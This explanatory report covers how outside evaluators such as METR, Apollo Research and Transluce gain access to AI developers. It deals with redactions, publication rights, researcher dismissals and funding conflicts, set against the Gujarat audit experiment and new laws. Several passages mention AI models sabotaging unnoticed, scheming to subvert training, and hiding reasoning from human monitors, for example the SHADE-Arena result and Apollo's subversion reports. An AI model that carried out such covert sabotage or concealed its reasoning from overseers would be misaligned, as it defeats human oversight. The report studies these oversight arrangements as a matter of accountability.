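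METR also interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone at Anthropic had blown the whistle about the report. METR published its checklist of questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

The review changed while METR and Anthropic were discussing it. One draft listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR said that Anthropic had dealt with many of its objections by improving the report. This is good for the report's accuracy, but it makes the number of criticisms in a published review a poor guide to how many the evaluator started with.

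In March 2026 METR examined five redactions in a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It accepted all five in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* but criticised some details. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property, and METR pointed out that one of these contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

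Besides the redacted material, the public couldn't see a private exchange in which METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. METR withdrew one criticism after Anthropic explained why Opus 4.6 had become more willing to help with AI safety research. The explanation satisfied METR, but readers don't know what it was.

Private answers can also give the public information that a company's own report lacks. Anthropic had reported a worrying score on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model probably did worse than reported, and METR published this. Anthropic's explanation left METR slightly less worried about the model's skill at deception but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected mistakes.

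A company can avoid redacting evidence by leaving it out of its report. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it had no specific redactions to judge. But the section relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published more of them.

### When the trade secret is also the evidence

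Most of the redactions METR approved in 2025 and March 2026 had little bearing on its conclusions. The exception was redacted information in the 2025 report about differences between models, which METR relied on to judge how capable Opus 4 was and whether the findings also applied to Opus 4.1. By the autumn METR was studying how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, and why. The reasons for the acceleration were both the best evidence and the information a competitor would most want.

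*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

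The public wording, "less than two", was consistent with the central estimate, but few readers would have guessed how close to two that estimate was. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR could make this criticism only because it had read both versions and the terms of its agreement allowed it to publish its objections. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR wrote that the public report overall "understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

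METR's study used internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, but redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates.

METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed METR to state that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on that material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is more useful than a general notice because readers can see which conclusions depend on hidden evidence. But METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

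METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine them. Another team might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, but it can't make that case while the evidence is redacted.

### The promises of September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access".

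Researchers quickly set out what such promises should mean. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, attracted more than 200 signatures, including those of Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and several heads of evaluation organisations. The signatories listed five conditions for placing evaluators inside a company:

1. Evaluators should be independent, with full editorial control, and should disclose conflicts of interest. No AI company should own them, be a significant customer in other business or make a reward depend on their findings.
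2. Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter. Redaction should have a time limit and protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
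4. Companies should not be able to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, for instance by suing them, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such a finding.
5. Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff. The exceptions should protect sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

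These conditions cover much more than permission to publish a critical conclusion. A time limit on redaction, for example, matters because without one a company could delay a report until its findings were out of date.

The signatories offered the AEF-1 standard as an example of how to put such conditions into a formal agreement. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. METR (2025) reported that its staff contributed to the standard. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early adopters. Many of those who wrote or signed these documents work for organisations that would benefit from better access, but they would also have to accept the duties of disclosure.

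### Negotiations over trade secrets

Reuters reported that the companies were more demanding in private. Two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. One of the two people said that Anthropic's position in some of the talks seemed to have changed by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked and built a relationship with the company.

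OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and it said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This doesn't settle the dispute, because a company can still weaken a finding by redacting the evidence for it. Reuters saw a contract between an AI company and an evaluation firm that allowed the firm to publish confidential information only with the company's consent.

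The companies have a serious case for secrecy. An evaluator who spends months inside a developer may learn which experiments failed, which training methods worked and how much computing power those methods needed. That knowledge could save a competitor a great deal of money, even if nobody copied a file. Technology companies routinely require firms they work with to keep such information confidential. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them another reason to protect their most valuable assets.

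McCandlish argues that disclosure would help other developers go faster. That argument is convenient for Anthropic, because secrecy also protects its commercial lead, but it could still be right. METR's approval of earlier redactions is also evidence that companies don't use the trade-secret argument only to avoid embarrassment.

Evaluators can reduce some of the risk. METR (2026) restricts most of its services to logins from approved devices, limits which programs can run on its computers, and lets researchers read transcripts only from models they have permission to see. These measures protect against hackers and careless handling of files, but an evaluator who moves to another company may still remember a training method she learned about.

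To deal with that problem, the companies discussed having their employees watch evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But an employee is less likely to criticise her managers if a colleague is listening. And if the ban applied to whole organisations, it would stop METR from comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, which is one of the main benefits of having outside specialists.

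### Anthropic's three tiers and OpenAI's four agreements

On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day, dividing evaluators into three tiers and placing METR in the highest. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November.

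| | Anthropic, tiers 1 and 2 | Anthropic, tier 3 (METR) | OpenAI, Apollo Research | OpenAI, other assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Tier 1: narrow investigations. Tier 2: more information | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods | METR: one large training run, and monitoring. Transluce: OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire: the inner workings of models in training |
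| Excluded information | More than for METR | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property | Transluce: models and documents OpenAI has not approved. METR: anything outside the agreed access |
| Staff contact | Less than for METR | Staff may speak as they would to a colleague, except on excluded subjects | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names | Transluce: researchers OpenAI has approved. Others: depends on the evaluation |
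| Approval or veto | Tier 1: Anthropic must approve. Tier 2: no approval needed | No veto | No veto over conclusions | OpenAI redacts before publication |
| Redaction grounds | Tier 1: part of approval. Tier 2: similar to METR's | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information |
| Right to object publicly | Tier 2: may challenge redactions | May say whether redactions were justified, without revealing their content | May explain how redactions limit the conclusions | May disclose major redactions, according to OpenAI |
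| Duration | SecureBio's current work covers one chapter of a report | No end date announced | Four months | METR's first phase covers one training run |

Anthropic's terms for METR are the most generous in the table. The six METR evaluators can learn from ordinary conversations with staff, whereas an outsider who can only request documents has to know what to ask for. The evaluators can also say publicly that a redaction is unjustified. In Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is, because Anthropic, unlike a bank, can choose its evaluator and ask it to leave.

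The exclusion of model architecture may become important, because a model's architecture, or basic design, can determine how much of its reasoning appears in words that a person can read. If Anthropic adopted a design that hid more of this reasoning, METR might notice the effect in the model's behaviour without being allowed to see the cause.

Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier have much less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards, although SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous report. According to Infobae, Anthropic lists the freedom to publish without prior restrictions among the things an evaluator needs, but the lowest tier doesn't provide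 it.

A careless report on biosecurity work might help someone make a weapon, which is a reason to give Anthropic approval rights over such reports. But a narrow power to remove dangerous details would address that risk without letting Anthropic withhold the rest.

OpenAI's agreements with evaluators differ. Under one, METR is to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR can sample versions of the model from different points in the run and read records of the model's behaviour. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access, which gives it more freedom than a fixed list of tests would. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, Mother Jones reported, that the work would be less extensive than METR had proposed. METR had written in October that, ideally, evaluators' access to code and infrastructure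 should be comparable to an employee's.

METR also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Goodfire will use its own software to study models during training and help OpenAI's researchers correct unwanted behaviour. This resembles contract work, but Goodfire has shown some independence. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

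### Apollo's access to staff and the attestation rule

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has the most detailed rules on what evaluators may do with information from employees. OpenAI will provide code, datasets and results from reinforcement learning, including the available reasoning and the rewards the model received, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI has promised not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, but this is hard to enforce because Apollo can't check why OpenAI withheld something Apollo hasn't seen.

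Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training encourages subversion and the other on evaluations, internal use and whether subversion would be detectable. The reports will include questions that Apollo couldn't assess.

It can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. An attestation is a formal confirmation that a statement is true. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI turned off a monitor for three days during a training run. Apollo could then do one of three things:

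- It could look for a gap in the monitor's logs. If it found one, it could report the interruption, subject to redaction.
- It could ask OpenAI to attest to the interruption. If OpenAI agreed, Apollo could publish the information on that basis.
- If OpenAI declined and Apollo had no other evidence, Apollo could report that OpenAI had refused an attestation and explain how this limited its conclusions.

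In the last case, the reader might learn that Apollo couldn't confirm that monitoring was continuous, but not that an engineer had said it stopped. A careful reader would be suspicious, although OpenAI might have refused because the engineer was mistaken.

The rule has some merit. Engineers misremember things, and an evaluator shouldn't publish an accusation after one conversation, just as journalists look for a second source. If OpenAI attests to a false statement, it also becomes responsible for it in a way it wouldn't be for an employee's casual remark.

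But a journalist doesn't normally need confirmation from the organisation she is investigating. Asking for an attestation could also expose the engineer. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview, so if only four of them knew about the monitor, OpenAI could easily work out who had talked. An engineer who foresees this may say nothing.

If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, the evaluators have to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. This makes the arrangement unsuitable for someone who wants to report a problem that her managers are hiding.

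Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also criticised the lack of access to OpenAI's Slack, the messaging system its staff use. She argued that employees can help outsiders find their blind spots, and that employees' Slack messages would show what they said about a problem before they knew an evaluator would ask.

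OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. It said no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

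### How the terms compare with the promises

Anthropic has largely kept Amodei's promise in its dealings with METR, although it can still remove evidence. It has not kept the promise with evaluators in the lowest tier, who need approval to publish. METR's access nearly meets the AI Evaluator Forum's condition, but it excludes model architecture, and the signatories would allow exceptions only for data belonging to customers and other third parties.

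The heavily redacted study is an imperfect guide to how the new arrangement will work. McCandlish said it began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The arrangement won't be properly tested until METR's embedded team wants to publish something that Anthropic would rather keep secret. If the "narrow" categories for redaction include anything that might help a competitor, METR could again have most of its best evidence redacted.

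OpenAI has not given its assessors employee-like access in any ordinary sense, since employees aren't usually limited to an approved list of colleagues and don't usually lose access to the company's messages. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to admit them voluntarily, but concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's commitment. He also noticed that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord without mentioning that commitment.

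OpenAI does better than Anthropic on one of the Forum's conditions. It announced four organisations with different specialities, whereas METR was still the only organisation in Anthropic's highest tier in mid-October. Several narrow assessments may reveal problems that a single team would miss, but they could all miss a problem that lies outside every agreed scope.

Evaluators have accepted terms below the standard they advocate. Jacob Steinhardt, who heads Transluce, signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity, and two months later his organisation accepted an arrangement in which OpenAI approves which researchers Transluce may speak to. Accepting such terms is not necessarily hypocritical, since an evaluator who refuses every imperfect offer may learn nothing. Apollo called its own pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access. But if every evaluator accepts imperfect terms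 for fear of learning nothing, the company has little need to improve its offer.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

In September 2026 OpenAI's security staff asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. OpenAI suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside researcher, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. OpenAI fired all three about a week later.

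Balesni said that OpenAI's investigators identified the outsider as Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation, and said he had warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access. He communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal.

Balesni knew Greenblatt through a different project. Both wanted AI companies to avoid designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning from people. Balesni said that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it.

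On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak, and its security staff questioned the three researchers and others. Greenblatt denied giving confidential information to The Information, and the three researchers said they had never shared confidential information outside the company.

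The two sides disagree about why the researchers were dismissed. OpenAI said that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The Associated Press (2026) reported that OpenAI described a "breach of trust" but gave no further details. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

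The researchers said they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. Korbak said OpenAI told him he had dealt with a third party through unapproved channels, although talking to METR was part of his job. He defended disappearing messages as a basic security practice.

Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem, so it is unclear what the problem was.

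These accounts don't establish whether any of the three leaked a secret. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more about its models. Or it may have punished people for contacts it had encouraged or tolerated. An outsider can't decide between these explanations without seeing the messages and the policies that the researchers allegedly broke. The disappearance of some messages doesn't show what they contained.

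The dismissals could affect evaluators whichever account is correct. Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone in a dispute with the company, but the fear would be understandable, because an employee who doesn't know which conversation with an evaluator might get her fired has good reason to avoid all of them. The three wrote to OpenAI's board and safety bodies in October, urging the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

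OpenAI kept working with METR. It signed the November agreement after METR had hired Greenblatt, which makes it less likely that the company wanted to exclude METR altogether. Korbak responded to the new programme by calling Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly.

Korbak has also called for clear rules on how staff can deal with auditors. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo supplies some, because approved employees are now named on a list they can point to. But the agreement gives them no way to speak to Apollo about a problem and be sure that OpenAI won't find out.

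## Who pays outside monitors, and what payment does to findings

An evaluator may also soften a finding to please whoever is paying. The best evidence comes from a field experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors, then sent independent teams to measure the pollution.

### The old audit system in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its air and water pollution.

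*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the system's safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

However, plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

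### The experiment and its results

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, the researchers randomly placed about half of them under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
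- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. These auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but only 41% did in the re-checks. The auditors had reported 73% of their readings as just under the limit, low enough to show compliance without looking suspiciously clean.

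Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

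### Which change made the difference

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much of the 80% came from central payment and how much from the re-checks. The figure also comes from the final season, when auditors were already earning more for accuracy. For both reasons, it should not be cited as the effect of central payment alone.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new system, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

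The higher fee alone is unlikely to have been enough to make auditors report accurately. An auditor who did the work properly under the new system received about 21,000 rupees more than one who invented readings under the old system, but spent about 26,000 more. An auditor could have made the most money by taking the higher fee and still inventing readings, but the re-checks probably discouraged this. Duflo and colleagues also found evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, though not from a randomised comparison.

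They argue that the changes depended on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor could gain customers by being known as lenient, despite occasional re-checks. If an outsider assigned the auditors but the fee was too low, the auditors couldn't afford to take the measurements.

### Credit ratings paid for by the companies rated

Credit rating agencies face a similar conflict when a company pays for its own rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies themselves. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

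We would expect this result if the agency treated its most valuable customers more gently. But the evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because nobody assigned the companies to agencies at random, and companies that bring an agency a lot of business may also be harder to rate. The study is still a reason to consider how much future business an evaluator could lose, as well as whether it receives a fee.

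### Donations, fees and investment in AI monitoring

METR's money comes largely from donors. According to CNBC (2026), METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Donors may pay a commitment over several years, so the figures are not directly comparable, but METR's funding has clearly grown a lot. It plans to spend the money on work that includes studying models' capabilities, testing companies' monitoring and investigating incidents.

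METR's rule against payment from AI companies also covers its work inside them. It took no fee from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, and it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. Even without paying, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of that evaluation, although METR approved the final text.

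In September 2026 Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting and technology company, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes testing safeguards and assessing whether models act in line with human values. Anthropic pays for the work directly. It said publicly that the work was urgent and that no settled system existed for funding independent evaluation.

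Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025, so Accenture could lose more than an evaluation fee if a critical report damaged Anthropic's reputation or the partnership. This is hard to reconcile with the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which recommended that evaluators have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen's work for the energy company Enron is a notorious precedent for this kind of conflict. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and that it ignored signs of fraud. The case shows why an evaluator should disclose its other business with a client along with its fee, though it doesn't show that Accenture will act as Andersen did.

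Other evaluators have investors. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models perform tasks in particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. Investors expect a return, so a company like this eventually needs paying customers. Customers choosing between models benefit from accurate scores. But if the developers being scored became important customers, Vals AI would face the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors.

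A developer can also pay for one test without funding the whole organisation, as OpenAI did when it commissioned FrontierMath from Epoch AI.

Governments also provide funding, for instance through the UK institute's support for METR. Public money makes an evaluator less dependent on developers, but officials have their own interests. An evaluator that relied on a government eager for the AI industry to grow might hesitate to publish bad news about the industry.

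### Whether OpenAI pays its four assessors

Transluce has published clearer terms than the other three organisations that OpenAI admitted in November 2026. Neither Transluce nor its staff accept payment from OpenAI for the six-week pilot. OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and temporary workspace.

METR's general rule means it should receive no fee either. It is less clear whether OpenAI pays Apollo Research or Goodfire. OpenAI promised Apollo the tools and computing power it needs for its tests, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes, but this support isn't a fee. Goodfire's role looks like contract work, but that doesn't prove OpenAI is paying for it.

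Apollo also offers software called Watcher, and Transluce offers software called Docent. If a developer became a major buyer of either product, the evaluator selling it would have a commercial reason to please that developer, even if the evaluator did the assessment for free.

### Dependence without a fee

Transluce's pilot shows that working without a fee only partly guarantees a monitor's independence. OpenAI reviews the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings.

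Transluce has some protection if OpenAI quietly obstructs its work. It will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and it can take a dispute directly to the Safety and Security Committee.

Transluce also has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The two plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader access, but they haven't settled the details. The pilot starts in early December and lasts six weeks, so Transluce may be writing its first report while it negotiates the second assessment. An evaluator in this position could lose future access by being too critical, even though it isn't paid.

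METR has a longer relationship with Anthropic to protect, having published seven reviews or tests of the company's models, risk reports and monitoring between October 2025 and November 2026. This experience helps METR notice when a claim has changed or a problem has returned. But METR could not do a large part of its work if Anthropic stopped cooperating.

Access may also help an evaluator raise money from donors. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) prominently features its assessment of four companies' internal models and emphasises its "unprecedented access". If a developer withdrew that access, METR might find it harder to persuade donors that it could do important work. Donations to a monitor can therefore depend indirectly on the goodwill of the companies it studies, although METR's existing commitments should help it survive a dispute.

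Outside monitors with enough money can buy some of the services that developers give them for free. The $400,000 in credits that OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators equalled about 3% of the contributions METR received in 2024. METR could buy that much use of a public model with its new funds, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model or a company's internal records if the developer refused.

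Evaluators can also depend on developers through their careers. Koivula and Tlaie warn that evaluators may later take jobs at companies they have assessed, or may still own shares from an earlier job. Employees who leave a developer often have to wait before selling their shares, and during that time a critical report could reduce the evaluator's own savings. Banning everyone who has worked at a developer would remove the conflict, but it would also exclude many of the people who understand the systems best.

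OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among the protocols for its assessors. A waiting period can stop an assessor from taking a job at the company right after assessing it. It is less useful if the company can promise her a later job, or if she owns its shares throughout the assessment.

Donors can have conflicts too. Jaan Tallinn, for example, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose AI Safety Index grades Anthropic and its competitors. Someone comparing the grades should know about this connection, though it doesn't show that the grades are biased. Monitors that all relied on the same few donors might also avoid the same questions, even if none of them took money from a developer.

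It is hard to measure how much any of this changes what evaluators publish. METR admits that such concerns have affected its drafting, but it has also criticised Anthropic publicly. No experiment like the one in Gujarat has shown whether paid and unpaid AI evaluators reach different conclusions about the same model.

### A common fund for evaluations

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. That would be about $10 million for a company that spent $19 billion, and $50 million for one that spent $100 billion. Koivula and Tlaie compare these amounts to the average audit fees of large American companies.

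An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would set qualifications for evaluators and rotate them after a certain period with one company. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated could face sanctions.

Anthropic also favours pooled or government funding in the long term, although it pays Accenture directly for now. With such funding, evaluators would no longer have to win each contract from the company they assess. That requirement was the main weakness of Gujarat's old system.

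But the proposal omits the random re-checks, one of the most important parts of the Gujarat experiment. Without them, an evaluator could still do careless work or accept a favour from the company. Rotation and qualifications are poor substitutes, because Gujarat's old system already had both.

The experiment also did not test a levy on polluters, because the researchers raised the central fund's money themselves. If AI companies paid into a fund voluntarily, they could threaten to stop paying after a series of harsh reports. The Frontier Model Forum, which Koivula and Tlaie suggest should start the fund, is the developers' industry body. A compulsory levy would make the fund's income more secure, but someone independent of the companies would still have to choose the evaluators.

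### Assignment, re-checks and disclosure

Random assignment worked in Gujarat because many certified auditors could do roughly the same job. The 42 audit firms in the first year had more capacity than the experiment needed. AI evaluation has perhaps a few dozen organisations, and most of them can't replace SecureBio's virologists or Goodfire's specialists in the inner workings of models. A third party could still choose the evaluator for each job, either directly or at random from a short list of qualified teams.

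Re-checking would be easiest for tests with definite answers. If an evaluator planted 40 acts of sabotage to test a company's monitoring software, another team could repeat some of them on the same version and see whether the software caught them. A funder could then reward the evaluator for accuracy, as the researchers did with auditors in Gujarat.

Open-ended work is harder to re-check because two competent teams might read the same transcripts and disagree about whether a model intended to deceive anyone. A bonus for matching the other team could encourage evaluators to give the conventional answer and leave out a correct but unusual finding. For this kind of work, it would be better for the second team to publish its reasoning and any disagreement. The developer would then have to give both teams access or preserve the evidence for the second one.

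Publishing conflicts of interest is much easier to arrange, and it would help readers distinguish Accenture's position from METR's. Evaluators could disclose fees, free computing, other business, shareholdings and any agreement about future work. The disclosures would need to be specific, because a reader told only that an evaluator received "support" can't tell whether it was a desk and a laptop or a large part of its budget.

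Disclosure alone would not have fixed the audits in Gujarat, because everyone already knew that the plants paid the auditors. The regulator had responded by only skimming most reports. This may have hurt honest auditors too, since the regulator had little reason to read their reports more carefully than the rest.

A more modest reform would be to pay evaluators up front, so that their fee doesn't depend on their conclusions. Duflo and colleagues note that a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and credit rating agencies required companies to pay for ratings this way. An AI developer that paid in full before an evaluation began couldn't withhold the fee after reading the draft, but it could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time.

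Even a well-designed fund couldn't make a developer give access to the evaluator the fund selected. The plants in the Gujarat experiment were legally required to submit audits and could lose their water and electricity if they refused. Yet in each year of the experiment, about 30% of the plants under the new system submitted no audit, some because they had closed or disputed that the rules applied to them.

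## Laws and agreements that oblige developers to admit outsiders

Illinois' SB 315, which became law in the summer of 2026, requires large AI developers to hire outside auditors, a duty much like that of Gujarat's factories. It is the first American law to do so, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Congress is considering a stricter bill, the FRONTIER Act. The EU combines voluntary commitments with legal powers, and the White House has a pledge from six companies.

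| Instrument | Who must admit an outsider | Who chooses the outsider | What the company must show | Who sees the result | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before | The developer | Evidence that it follows its published safety framework | State officials and the public, after the developer's redactions | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
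| FRONTIER Act (July text), yearly audit | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | The developer | Records, staff and systems needed to check that it follows its framework | Federal officials; the public, after redactions | Fines of up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), licensed verifier | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | The developer, from a licensed group | Records, staff and systems needed to judge whether its safeguards are adequate | Federal officials in full; the public, after redactions | Fines of up to $1 million a day |
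| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed it | The company | Enough access and information to test the model | The EU's AI Office; the public at most sees a summary | The company must show that it complies with the AI Act in another way |
| EU AI Act, Commission evaluations | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | The Commission | The model, including source code if necessary | The Commission | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
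| White House Accord | The six signatories | The company | Not specified | A committee of the company's board | Nothing |

Only the Commission's powers clearly allow an official to send in an evaluator whom the company did not pick.

### Illinois's yearly audits

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology distributor, the yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028 and the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer.

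The law firm Cooley (2026) sees a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their procedures work. But the auditor measures each company against a framework that the company wrote. Suppose one developer promises to investigate every serious alert from its monitoring software within 24 hours, and another promises to do so "in a timely manner". If both take three days, the first has broken its promise and the second probably hasn't. The audit could therefore give companies a reason to promise less.

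The auditor also examines the developer's "internal controls", including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough power. The Act doesn't otherwise define the term, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out, so a good auditor could examine these controls much more closely than a lenient one.

The developer then decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It publishes a summary and the redacted report, and sends the redacted report to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. It must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), so the removed passages should still exist if something goes wrong later.

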